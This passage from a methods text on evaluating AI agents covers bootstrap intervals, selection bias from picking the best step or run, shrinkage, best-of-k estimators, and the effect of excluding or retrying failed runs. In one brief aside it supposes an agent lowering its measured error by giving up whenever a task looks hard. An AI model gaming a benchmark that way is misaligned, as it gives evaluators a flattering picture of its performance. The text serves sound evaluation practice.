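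### Published intervals over runs and over cases

In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) tested coding agents on 101 bugs in AL, the programming language of a Microsoft business application. Each agent attempted the full set of tasks five times, and each of these runs gave one success rate. Sun and Hansen computed a bootstrap interval from the five rates, using the BCa method and 10,000 resamples. Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot had an average success rate of 65.1%, with an interval of 62.6% to 67.6%. They state that the interval reflects variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks.

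Five rates are a small sample for a BCa bootstrap interval. If the BCa interval is too narrow by the same factor as a percentile interval would be, a t interval would extend about 4 points either side of the average instead of 2.5.

The interval would widen much more if it also had to cover new tasks. Copilot with Opus 4.6 solved 51 of the tasks all five times, but succeeded in only 74 of 250 attempts on the other 50. Regardless of how those 74 successes are distributed among the 50 tasks, an interval based on the variation between tasks would extend about 7 to 9 points on either side. The published interval is about a third as wide as one that would cover new bugs of the same kind.

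When comparing agents, Sun and Hansen do use the differences between tasks. They subtract one agent's number of successes on each task from the other's, then calculate how often randomly flipping the signs of these differences would produce a total at least as large. With Opus 4.6, the Claude Code harness scored 3.4 points higher than Copilot, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.075). Within Copilot, Opus 4.6 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.5, which was significant (p = 0.026).

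*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) resamples test cases instead of runs. The benchmark covers seven kinds of space-mission planning, such as scheduling satellite photographs, with five cases of each kind. Each agent has one recorded run per case, with a score usually between 0 and 100. Wang and colleagues took the percentile interval over all 3,125 ordered resamples of the five cases, using the same calculation as in the agent example.

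The intervals are often very wide. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged 12.25 on designing relay networks, with an interval of 0 to 36.75. Those figures are consistent with one case scoring about 61 and four scoring zero, with the upper end being the mean of a resample that includes the successful case three times. OpenCode with MiniMax M2.7 scored zero on all five relay cases, so its interval is 0 to 0. Wang and colleagues warn that this does not show the agent would score zero on unseen cases. An agent that scored above zero on 45% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of scoring zero on all five.

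Wang and colleagues also say that their intervals do not estimate variation across repeated runs. The intervals still include some of that variation, because each case's score came from its own run and depends partly on luck. But with only one run per case, nobody can separate luck from the difficulty of the cases or tell how much the average would change if the agent tried the same five cases again.

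A supplementary experiment suggests that scores could change a lot between replicate runs. OpenCode with Qwen3.6-27B attempted five photograph-selection cases three times, and its average scores for the three runs were 43.8, 26.9 and 34.0. On one case it scored 64.4 once and zero twice. One other zero came from a provider failure before the model started.

The typical interval in *BC-Bench* is 3 to 5 points wide, while many in *AstroAgentBench* are 20 to 60 points wide. The *AstroAgentBench* intervals include uncertainty from the choice of cases, of which there are only five. The *BC-Bench* intervals leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so their narrower width doesn't mean that the benchmark measures agents ten times as precisely.

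In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents made three attempts to locate the cause of each of 120 bugs in distributed software. The paper averages the three attempts for each bug, then resamples the bugs to show how much the result depends on which ones were chosen. It separately reports the variation between attempts at the same bug, which shows how consistent the agent is.

They also bootstrap the differences between agents, using the same resampled bugs for both. GPT-5.5 found 70.0% of the faulty code blocks on average (interval 63.1% to 76.7%) and GPT-5.2-Codex found 59.5% (51.7% to 67.1%). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the 10.5-point difference runs from 6.3 to 15.1 points, which excludes zero. Because both models were tested on the same bugs, much of the variation between bugs cancels in the difference.

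The bugs come from only 11 software systems, and bugs in the same system may be alike. If so, the 120 bugs amount to fewer than 120 independent cases. Jiang and colleagues recalculated GPT-5.4's average leaving out one system at a time, and it changed by at most 2.1 points. No single system therefore dominates the result, but this check does not widen the interval to account for similarity between bugs.

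### Agent trajectories and simulation trajectories

In molecular simulation, a trajectory records the particles' positions at successive moments, called frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames may contain no more information than a few hundred independent ones. Resampling individual frames would make an average look far too precise.

Researchers use a block bootstrap instead. They cut the trajectory into blocks of consecutive frames, each longer than the time over which frames resemble one another, and resample whole blocks to preserve the similarity within them. The method works when the simulation has reached equilibrium, because every block then samples the same behaviour.

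An agent's trajectory does not meet that condition because the agent keeps changing its model, so early steps are not interchangeable with late ones. A run of 20 steps would also provide very few blocks. Block resampling of one run therefore cannot substitute for several replicates.

Some projects contain both kinds of trajectory. In *ColPackAgent*, Ding and Do (2026) had an agent simulate hard disks in two dimensions and find the pressure at which they freeze. They instructed the agent to use a block bootstrap, with 50 frames per block by default, and to check that the blocks were long enough. One of the agent's two estimates was 9.151, with a 95% interval of 9.148 to 9.155. The published value they used for comparison is 9.185, well outside the interval.

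The interval covers only the statistical noise within the simulations. According to Ding and Do's instructions, it does not account for the choice of pressures, the limited number of disks or any failure to reach equilibrium. Dropping one pressure from the analysis moved the estimate by as much as 0.155, more than 20 times the width of the interval.

The agent chose the pressures and the number of disks, and another run might have chosen differently. To measure that variation, the researchers would need to repeat the whole agent run several times and treat each run's final estimate as one observation.

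## Estimates and intervals that allow for selection

The best steps in the agent example score 2.1, 2.3, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2 on the selection set. Resampling these five scores gives a percentile interval of 2.08 to 2.32 around their average of 2.20, and the t interval is 2.00 to 2.40. On fresh cases the same five steps average 3.00, far above both intervals. Each score is the lowest of 20, so all five are too low by a similar amount. The bootstrap misses this shared error because it measures only how much the scores differ from one another.

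### Why resampling fails for a minimum

Resampling the test cases and choosing the best step again each time makes the bias larger. In the earlier case of 20 equally good steps with independent noise, the true value is 3.00 and the lowest observed score averages 2.18. Resampling adds a second layer of noise of about the same size, which multiplies the total noise by about √2, so the lowest score in a resample averages about 1.84. An interval built from these resamples would be centred further from 3.00 than the originally reported score.

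A different problem arises when the evaluator reports the best of several runs. The models that the agent submitted score 3.0, 3.1, 2.8, 3.3 and 8.8 on fresh cases, so the best run scores 2.8. The chance that a resample of n runs contains the best one is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is 67% for five runs. In 67% of resamples, then, the minimum is exactly 2.8, and in the rest it is higher. The percentile interval runs from 2.8 to 3.1. It cannot extend below 2.8, although a second set of five runs would have an even chance of containing a better run than any in the first. More runs do not solve this, because the chance falls only to 63% (1 − 1/e) as n grows. However many runs there are, nearly two thirds of the resamples return the same single value.

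### Fixing the step in advance

The simplest remedy is to decide before the run which step will count. The evaluator can specify the last step, or the step the agent names as its answer, and score only that one. The test scores then do not affect the choice, so there is no same-data bias and the usual intervals over replicates apply. This approach needs no extra test cases. In the example, the result is 4.20, because the score of 8.8 in replicate 5 counts in full.

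The rule fails if test scores reach the agent during the run, or if the evaluator looks at several steps before settling on the rule. It may also pass over a better step, but that loss can be small. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied a similar choice in language model training, where developers save copies of the model (checkpoints) during training and keep one. Within a training run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. Across 60 runs on mathematics problems, choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 310 validation examples gained 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with an interval of −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by another common measure, the probability the model assigned to the correct answers, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

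Chang and colleagues treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive, not as proof that the two rules are equally good. Agent runs also differ from ordinary training runs because an agent can replace a working model with a broken one in its last step.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

An evaluator who wants to choose a step can choose it on one set of cases and report its score on a second set. In the example, this gives a score of 3.00, with a t interval over replicates of 2.75 to 3.25. The second set must come from the same population as the cases of interest, and the evaluator must use it only once, because trying another step after a disappointing score would make it a selection set too.

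Splitting requires more test cases, or leaves fewer for selection and for reporting. Splitting the 100 cases into halves raises the standard error of the estimated 95th percentile of an exponential distribution from 0.44 to 0.62, and only two or three cases in each half lie beyond the percentile. The evaluator can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two reported scores. The selected step may differ between the halves, in which case the average describes the selection procedure and not any one model.

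A smaller selection set also makes the choice less reliable, though the size of the effect varies. In the mathematics runs that Chang and colleagues studied, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on independent questions by only 0.32 points. In 12 new runs with common-sense questions, increasing it from 32 examples to 1,024 improved accuracy by 0.87 points. When candidates are this similar, an evaluator with few cases may do better to use most of them to estimate the chosen candidate's accuracy.

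Splitting the test items can also measure the bias. Chang and colleagues choose a checkpoint on one half of the items, score it on both halves, and compute its gain over the last checkpoint on each half. The difference between the two gains is the bias from selecting and scoring on the same data, for a selection set of that size. They average over 200 random splits of each run's items and then treat the run as one observation, because splits of the same items are not independent. A small audit set like Hu and Tang's measures the same bias with cases reserved from the start.

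### Running the chosen result again

A result may also look good because of the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. To correct for this, researchers can train the chosen version again with other seeds and report only the new scores. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) applies such a rule. The company asked agents built on 18 language models to train a small language model to a validation loss (an error measure) of 3.28 in as few training updates as possible. An agent could try an idea with a single training run, but to claim a record, it had to run a script that trained the model eight times on seeds it could not change. A fixed program accepted the claim only if the eight losses averaged below 3.27859.

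With the margin of 0.00141, a method whose true average is exactly 3.28 passes by luck about once in a thousand claims. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds, so the average of eight runs has a standard error of 0.00046, and the margin is about 3.1 times as large. The public leaderboard for this task had accepted the starting method at 3,250 updates, but the method needed 3,290 under the stricter eight-run rule.

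The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a single claim. If agents made 100 independent claims with methods at exactly 3.28, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one passed. Every claim also uses the same eight seeds, so an agent that makes many claims could gradually adapt its method to them. Using new seeds for each claim would prevent this.

Selection between runs also remains. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most agents, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. At that point, two runs of the same agent were typically about 54 updates apart. If results are roughly normal, the best of three would be about 40 updates ahead of the average run. The records are real, since each passed the eight-run test, but they show what an agent achieves in the best of several runs.

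Retraining with new seeds removes only the luck that comes from the seeds. In the agent example, the noise comes from the choice of 100 test cases, which retraining would not change. In the flight-delay experiment, retraining an agent's final code barely changed the score. The evaluator of such a benchmark needs new test cases more than new seeds.

### Repeating the selection inside each resample

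When there are no fresh cases, resampling can imitate them, provided that the evaluator scores the chosen step on cases that did not help to choose it. For one run, the starting point is the table of errors with a row for each of the 100 cases and a column for each of the 20 steps. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Draw 100 cases with replacement. On average about 63 different cases appear, and about 37 do not.
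2. Find the step with the lowest 95th percentile on the drawn cases.
3. Score that step on the cases left out.
4. Repeat many times and average the scores from the third step.

Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed a procedure of this kind in 2018. It takes little compute here because no models need retraining. Applying it to each replicate separately gives five corrected scores, and a t interval over those five describes the variation between runs.

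Scoring on the left-out cases is essential. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) describes a bootstrap correction that instead scores options within each resample. It estimates the bias as the average difference between the originally chosen option's score and the lowest score in the same resample. For the 20 equally good steps, these two scores average 2.18 and 1.84, so the estimated bias is 0.34, only 41% of the true 0.82. The corrected report would be 2.52 instead of 3.00.

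Their main proposal needs no resampling. In cross-validation with K groups of cases, or folds, each fold gives every candidate setting a score. The estimated bias is the average over folds of

(the fold's score for the chosen setting) − (the fold's lowest score for any setting).

Tibshirani and Tibshirani tested this bias correction on a classifier that distinguishes brain tumours from healthy tissue by the activity of 4,718 genes. They tuned it by ten-fold cross-validation on half of 128 samples. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, and the error on the other half was 8%. The estimated bias was 2.7 points, which gave a corrected error of 7.4%. When they repeated the experiment 100 times, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

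The correction can also overshoot. A single fold has fewer cases than the whole data set, so its scores are noisier and its lowest score is further below the truth. For equally good candidates with independent normal noise, the estimated bias with K folds averages √K − 1 times the true bias, or 2.2 times for ten folds and 1.2 for five. In the simulations with 40 cases and labels unrelated to the data, the true error of every classifier is 50%. A classifier that copies the labels of the most similar cases had a lowest cross-validation error of 43.0%, which the correction raised to 57.7% with ten folds and 52.4% with five. Those corrections are 2.1 and 1.3 times the true bias, close to the calculated values. For another classifier, ten folds gave nearly the right answer, so the calculation does not explain every case. Tibshirani and Tibshirani suggest that folds of only four cases make some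 classifiers behave erratically.

The estimated bias can't be negative, so the correction can only raise the error estimate or leave it unchanged. In a simulation with 400 cases and a real pattern in the data, the same classifier had a lowest cross-validation error of 29.1% and a test error of 28.4%. The correction raised the cross-validation estimate to 30.5%, further from the test error.

Tail percentiles are hard to estimate with either approach because each uses few cases. Five folds of the agent's 100 cases would contain 20 cases each, and the 95th percentile of 20 errors depends almost entirely on the largest two. For exponential errors, the type 7 95th percentile averages 2.80 on the 37 left-out cases, compared with 2.91 on all 100, so the corrected score would be slightly too low for a reason unrelated to selection.

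Resampling also has to repeat every choice that used the data. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of cross-validation for classifiers that use only a few selected genes. "External" cross-validation selects the genes again within each training subset, whereas "internal" cross-validation selects them once on all the data. The same problem arises when an agent saw the test scores while it worked. Choosing again among its 20 finished steps would correct only for the evaluator's choice. Correcting for the agent's own choices would mean running the agent again on every resample, which few evaluators could afford, so it is better to hide the scores from the agent.

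### Shrinking the winning score

Shrinkage corrects the winning score by moving it towards the average of the candidates. The noisier the score, the further it moves. Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that a candidate's measured value y has standard error s. The best estimate of its true value is

μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

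Shrinkage corrects for selection regardless of how the evaluator chose the candidate. In the earlier calculation for the best of five runs, b is 0.32, and shrinkage raises the average winning score from 2.38 to 2.80, the average true value of the chosen run. If all candidates are equally good, τ is zero and the formula returns the overall mean.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) used shrinkage to correct the results of a series of tests on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight cycles, agents studied recent conversations and proposed new versions of the chatbot's instructions. The company gave one to three of these to randomly assigned users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the version with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day, as long as it passed safety checks. The company adopted a new version in seven of the cycles.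 Compounding the seven measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%.

Only two of the seven gains were significant on their own. Zhu and colleagues estimated μ and τ from all 19 versions they had tested, including the losers. The average version improved retention by 1.02%, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88 points, well below the typical standard error of 3.05 points. Three of the cycles show how the correction depends on the noise:

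| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | b | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00 | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43 | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07 | 0.27 | 2.53% |

Cycle 1 had a larger measured gain than cycle 5 but a smaller corrected gain, because its measurement was much noisier. Compounding the corrected gains gives a total gain of 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%. As a check, the researchers simulated the selection process to estimate the bias in each cycle and subtracted it, which gave 11.1%. Both calculations use the same estimates of μ and τ, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

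The interval also treats μ and τ as known, although 19 versions give only rough estimates of them, and it assumes that the cycles are independent. A direct test of the final instructions against the original ones would have needed none of these assumptions, but the company ruled it out because it would not keep users on a version it believed to be worse. Shrinkage is most useful when, as here, nobody can repeat the measurement.

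The steps of a single agent run fit the assumptions poorly. Steps usually improve over time, so the early ones are a poor guide to the average quality of the late ones, and scores on the same test cases share much of their noise. Replicates fit better, but five of them give a very uncertain estimate of τ.

### Intervals built for winners

Selection also makes the usual 95% interval around a single winning score too optimistic. If 20 steps are equally good and their noise is independent and normal, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the lowest measured error misses the true error about 40% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. *Inference on Winners* (2024), by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, covers intervals that allow for selection. Statisticians have two basic ways to construct these intervals.

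One method is to make the intervals wide enough to cover all 20 true errors at once with 95% probability. The winner's interval is then valid whichever step wins. With independent noise, each interval must extend 3.02 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96. For a winning score of 2.18 and a standard error of 0.44, the interval is 0.85 to 3.51. This interval has the right coverage but is still centred on the biased score.

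The other way is to find the true errors that are compatible with the winning score, given that it beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 2.38, the winner's score must come from the part of its distribution below 2.38. Accounting for this gives a central estimate of 2.7 and an interval of about 1.4 to 5.8. The upper end is so high because a poor step that won by luck would typically score just below the runner-up. If the runner-up had scored much worse, the interval would be close to the usual one.

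Both calculations need the standard errors and correlations of all the scores, which are hard to estimate when each score is the 95th percentile of 100 cases. These intervals suit an evaluator who cannot obtain more scores. Scoring the winner on 100 fresh cases gives an unbiased estimate and a much narrower interval than 1.4 to 5.8.

### SIREN and unequal search budgets

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for systems that an automatic search has tuned, for example by trying many different instructions for a language model. They distinguish the score of the version that happened to win from the performance a user should expect from running the search and deploying what it returns. SIREN starts when the search has finished:

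1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search kept.
2. Take a pool of test items that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each candidate's held-out score by its weight, and add up the results.
5. Repeat with new random splits, and average. The main experiments use ten splits.

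The weights are the softmax of the candidates' scores on the scoring half. The result is the expected score of a user who picks one candidate at random, using these weights as probabilities.

For the interval, SIREN calculates how much each test item contributes to the estimate. An item affects the estimate directly when it is in the held-out half, and indirectly, by changing the weights, when it is in the scoring half. The software subtracts the average contribution from each item's contribution, multiplies each result by a random normal number, and adds up the products. It does this 2,000 times to see how much the total varies, without repeating the search or the splits. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items, the 95% intervals covered the target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. A simpler alternative, which resamples the items and repeats all the splits each time, gave intervals of almost the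 same width but took about 38 times as long. It still took less than a third of a second, so an evaluator could reasonably use it instead.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a large pool, the estimate is approximately normal and the interval has the right coverage. The proofs treat the shortlist as fixed, so the interval does not include the variation between searches. They also require independent test items, scores between 0 and 1, and weights that change smoothly with the scores.

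Always picking the top candidate violates the smoothness condition, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the choice completely. In a simulation with two candidates of similar quality, the intervals for this rule covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for smooth weights. The calculation left out the variation from different splits favouring different candidates, so it understated the standard deviation by up to 15%.

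The steps of one agent run could form the shortlist, but each replicate would have its own shortlist, and the variation between replicates would need a separate estimate. The proofs also cover only scores that are averages over items, which includes the share of cases beyond a tolerance but not a 95th percentile.

Another of their simulations compared systems that chose their best score from different numbers of candidates. Every candidate had the same true accuracy, 59.6%, and each system's reported score was its best candidate's score on 500 items. That score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. On the same items, a system with 50 candidates won 94% of the time against one with three. In six further pairings, where the two systems used separate items, the system with more candidates won 71% to 88% of the time, compared with the 50% a fair comparison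 would have given.

SIREN's estimates were within 0.4 points of the truth in this simulation, and it never declared a winner. It declares one only when two 95% intervals do not overlap, while the best-score rule compares two numbers. This stricter rule is part of the reason SIREN produced no false winners.

The results on real models are less clear. Zhang and colleagues tuned 11 language models on mathematics and law questions with two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The best observed score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target, depending on the subject and search method. Much of that gap may come from how the target is defined. These experiments set the temperature in the weight formula to 1, so two candidates with accuracies of 40% and 30% would get weights of about 52% and 48%. SIREN's target is then close to the average of the shortlist, which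 is lower than the score of its best member.

When the researchers compared each method with fresh data for its own target, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the best observed score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of the 176 combinations. The test pools had more than 1,000 items and the shortlists had at most ten candidates, so same-data bias should be small. An agent evaluation with 20 steps and 100 cases is closer to the simulations than to these tests.

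### Estimating the expected best of k runs

Sometimes the best of k runs is the stated target, because a user intends to run the agent k times and keep the best result. An evaluator with n runs, where n is at least k, can take the lowest score in every possible group of k runs and average these minimums. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest as X(1), ..., X(n), the average is

Σ X(i) × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k),

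where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The weight on X(i) is the share of groups in which it is the lowest score. This estimator is unbiased for the expected lowest score of k runs.

For the five submitted models and k = 2, there are ten groups. The lowest score is 2.8 in four of them, 3.0 in three, 3.1 in two and 3.3 in one, so the estimate is 2.97. The bootstrap provides an alternative that draws the k runs with replacement:

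| k | Without replacement (unbiased) | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 2.84 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 2.88 |

Drawing with replacement gives higher errors because the same run can appear more than once, which leaves fewer different runs to choose from. For k = 2, the 4% chance of drawing the 8.8 twice accounts for much of the difference.

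Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, nevertheless recommend drawing with replacement. They work with accuracies, so they estimate the highest score instead of the lowest. In simulations with 30 scores, the unbiased estimator varied most from sample to sample, and the estimator with replacement had the smallest mean squared error. They also trained two text classifiers 100 times each, with different settings, and repeatedly drew 15 to 30 results for each classifier. With k equal to the number drawn, the unbiased estimator picked the wrong classifier more often. In that case it equals the best observed score, which depends on a single run.

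So neither estimator should use a k close to n, and the unbiased one cannot estimate the best of more runs than the evaluator made. For pass-or-fail tasks, the unbiased estimator becomes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where c is the number of successful runs. With three successes in five runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in two attempts is 90%. Using the observed success rate of 60% as p in the usual pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give 84%. Estimates made this way are too low on average.

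"Unbiased" here refers to the lowest measured score, which luck in the test cases still lowers. The evaluator can estimate what a user would get by picking the winner of each group by its selection-set score and averaging the winners' fresh scores. For the best steps in the example and k = 2, the estimate is 2.10 from the selection-set scores and 2.89 from the fresh scores.

### Which methods deal with oracle selection

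Most of these methods correct the score of the chosen step without changing which step is chosen. In the agent example, they could at best remove the same-data bias of 0.80, leaving the 1.20 that comes from oracle selection.

| Method | Same-data bias | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| Step fixed in advance | Avoided | Avoided, if the agent or user could follow the rule |
| Separate selection and fresh sets | Removed | Remains, unless the user would have a similar selection set |
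| New seeds | Only the part due to seeds removed | Remains |
| Selection repeated in each resample | Mostly removed | Remains, unless the user would have a similar selection set |
| Shrinkage | Removed if the assumptions hold | Remains |
| Intervals built for winners | Included in the interval | Remains |
| SIREN | Removed for its weighted choice | Remains, unless the user could score the candidates |
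| Expected best of k runs | Removed only with fresh scores | Remains, unless the user can tell which run is best |

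## Excluding failed and outlying runs

In the example, the agent's submitted models score 3.0, 3.1, 2.8, 3.3 and 8.8 on fresh cases. Their mean is 4.20, with a percentile interval of 2.94 to 6.52. Without replicate 5, which scored 8.8, the mean is 3.05 and the interval is about 2.88 to 3.22. Excluding that one run lowers the reported error by 27% and makes the interval about a tenth as wide. Whether an evaluator may exclude a run depends on what went wrong in it, which the evaluator cannot determine from the score alone.

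### Faults, failures and extreme scores

The word "outlier" can refer to three kinds of run. In an infrastructure fault, the test setup spoils the run, for example because the model provider has an outage. In an agent failure, the agent produces no usable result because it crashes its program, runs out of time or never submits anything. The third kind is a valid run with an extreme score, such as replicate 5, in which the agent submitted a working model that was much worse than one it had built earlier.

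Excluding runs that hit infrastructure faults does not change the quantity being estimated if the faults occur regardless of how a run is going, but longer runs are more likely to hit one. If outages stop 5% of the runs in progress each hour, 95% of one-hour runs survive but only 66% of eight-hour runs do. If the agent takes longest when it is struggling, the surviving runs overstate its performance. Rerunning the stopped runs does not fully correct this, because outages also stop more of the long reruns. An evaluator who wants to know what a paying customer would receive may prefer to count provider outages as part of the result.

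Removing agent failures changes the quantity being estimated from the expected error of all runs to the expected error of runs that finish. An agent could then lower its measured error by giving up whenever a task looked hard. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, a run that ends without a submitted answer receives no score, so an average of the scores covers only the runs that finished.

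Removing valid runs with extreme scores means that the average estimates the expected error only for runs that do not go badly wrong, and users cannot ensure that they get only those runs. Removing even very few runs can change the result a lot, because a few huge errors can dominate a mean.

Out-of-memory errors can be hard to classify, because the test setup may be at fault if its memory limit is too tight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, asked agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and scored each agent on the share of running time it saved. They count running out of memory as the agent's failure. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found some with memory limits so tight that a correct solution could fail. They raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference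 solution and the checking program needed.

Runs stopped by a safety system can also be either counted as zero or left out. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology work. The agent's harness normally passes flagged requests to another model, but the test setup sent every request to the model under evaluation. Counting the three runs as zero gives a score of 59.4%, and leaving them out gives 65.6%. Liu and colleagues publish both figures and use the lower one in their ranking. The higher figure is not directly comparable with other agents' scores, which cover all 32 tasks.

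### What an outlier rule detects

An outlier filter removes runs because their scores are extreme. One common filter uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The filter flags any score more than three scaled MADs from the median.

In the example, the median is 3.1 and the distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 5.7. The MAD is 0.2 and the unit is 0.30, so the rule flags scores below 2.21 or above 3.99. Replicate 5 is 19 units from the median.

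A rule based on the mean and standard deviation would miss replicate 5. An extreme score inflates the standard deviation, so no score can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean of n scores. With five runs the limit is 1.79, and replicate 5 lies 1.78 standard deviations from the mean. A three-standard-deviation rule cannot flag any run when there are fewer than 11.

The MAD rule shows only that 8.8 is far from the other scores. If the agent goes this badly wrong in one run out of five, such scores correctly measure its behaviour. The rule can also flag good results. The best steps' fresh-set scores are 2.9, 3.2, 2.7, 3.1 and 3.1. A cut-off of 2.5 units, which is also common, would remove 2.7, the best of the five. A flag is a good reason to read the run's log and look for a fault.

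### Filtering after seeing the scores

Errors cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so the outliers of an error metric are usually bad runs, and removing them usually lowers the mean. Removing the worst run lowers the mean even when no run is unusual. With five normally distributed error scores, it lowers the expected mean by 0.29 standard deviations.

An evaluator who has already seen the 4.20 can unintentionally add to this bias. Several filters are defensible, each with several common cut-offs, and the one that gives 3.05 may seem the most sensible. Krishnamachari warns about the same kind of choice when researchers change their main metric or drop unfavourable ones after seeing the results.

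Filtering each agent's runs separately can also make identical agents look different. Suppose two identical agents make five runs each, and each run has a 20% chance of being bad and scoring near 8.8, and otherwise scores near 3. The MAD rule removes an agent's bad runs if there are one or two, but removes its good runs if there are three or more, because the median is then a bad score. In about 11% of comparisons, one agent's filtered average is near 3 and the other's is near 8.8. A significance test would almost always report a difference in these cases, because filtering leaves so little spread within each group. A test at the 5% level should report a difference between identical agents only 5% of the time. If the chance of a bad run is one in three, the 11% rises to 33%.

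André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must Be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, studied this practice in psychology, where many researchers filter each experimental condition separately. In simulated experiments and a reanalysis of existing data, false-positive rates reached 43%. The remedy is to apply one rule to all the runs pooled, ignoring which agent made them. This treats identical agents alike, but it can still hide a real difference because it removes more runs from an agent that is worse.

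### Filtering inside the bootstrap

The interval of 2.88 to 3.22 comes from resampling the four runs that remain after filtering. It omits the uncertainty from the filtering itself, since another set of five runs might contain no bad runs, or three. To include that uncertainty, the evaluator should draw five scores from the original five for each resample, apply the filter, and average the scores that remain.

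In the example, 181 of the 3,125 ordered resamples contain the 8.8 at least three times. The median is then 8.8 and the MAD is zero, so the rule removes all scores except 8.8 and the average is 8.8. These resamples are 5.8% of the total, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts from the upper tail, so the upper end of the interval is 8.8. The lower end is 2.8 for the same reason. Some software skips the filter when the MAD is zero, in which case the upper end is 6.52, the same as without a filter. Either way, the filtered result no longer looks precise.

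An exclusion limit fixed before the runs, such as an error of 5, is the same in every bootstrap resample. The interval around the remaining scores then stays narrow, but it applies only to runs below the limit. The share of runs above the limit has to be estimated separately.

### Retries as selection

Rerunning a poor run has much the same effect as deleting it. If an agent solves a task 60% of the time and the evaluator retries every failure once, the reported success rate is 84%. With two retries it is 94%. These rates are pass@2 and pass@3, but they would be reported as single-attempt results. In the example, if one run in five goes badly wrong, rerunning each bad run once would lower the expected error from 4.20 to about 3.28.

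In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) retries only runs that infrastructure faults stopped, and warns that retrying poor solutions would turn the benchmark into a search for the best of N attempts. A badly formatted answer counts as an ordinary failure. The software records the number of attempts and why each earlier one failed, and reports scores with and without the retries. The difference shows how much provider outages affected the result.

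Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, set out similar rules for a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent must respond to reports that arrive from helper agents while it works. They evaluated nine agents three times on every task in each of two settings. They score wrong answers and exhausted budgets as usual and never repeat a run because its score was low. If a documented fault spoils a run, they replace it with another under the same settings. Each planned run contributes exactly one valid score, never the best of several, and they do not count a missing score as zero.

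Zeng and colleagues also had human auditors check the automatic scoring in a random sample of 405 runs. The auditors agreed with it on 96.6% of items, and every disagreement traced back to an infrastructure fault. The team then searched all the runs for the same kinds of fault, repaired the setup and reran every affected run. Sampling at random and searching every run matter because an evaluator who looks for faults only in disappointing runs will explain away low scores and miss faults that raised scores.

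### How many runs evaluations leave out

Exclusions can be numerous even under careful rules. For an earlier version of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues accounted for all the runs of eight agents, each of which needed three scored runs on every task:

| What happened to the run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Connection to the model failed after repeated tries | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
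| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| Unclear error | 4 |
| Missing or faulty verification | 4 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same run | 13 |

Of these 1,195 runs, 341 (29%) ended because of a failed connection or an infrastructure problem. The 65 surplus runs were valid, so their exclusion deserves as much attention. Liu and colleagues kept the three most recent runs for each task, regardless of score. This rule is safe only if nobody starts an extra run because an earlier one scored badly. They state that the timing of replacements depended on which runs were missing and whether the models were available. In the current version, they fix each replacement in advance and use its result whatever it is.

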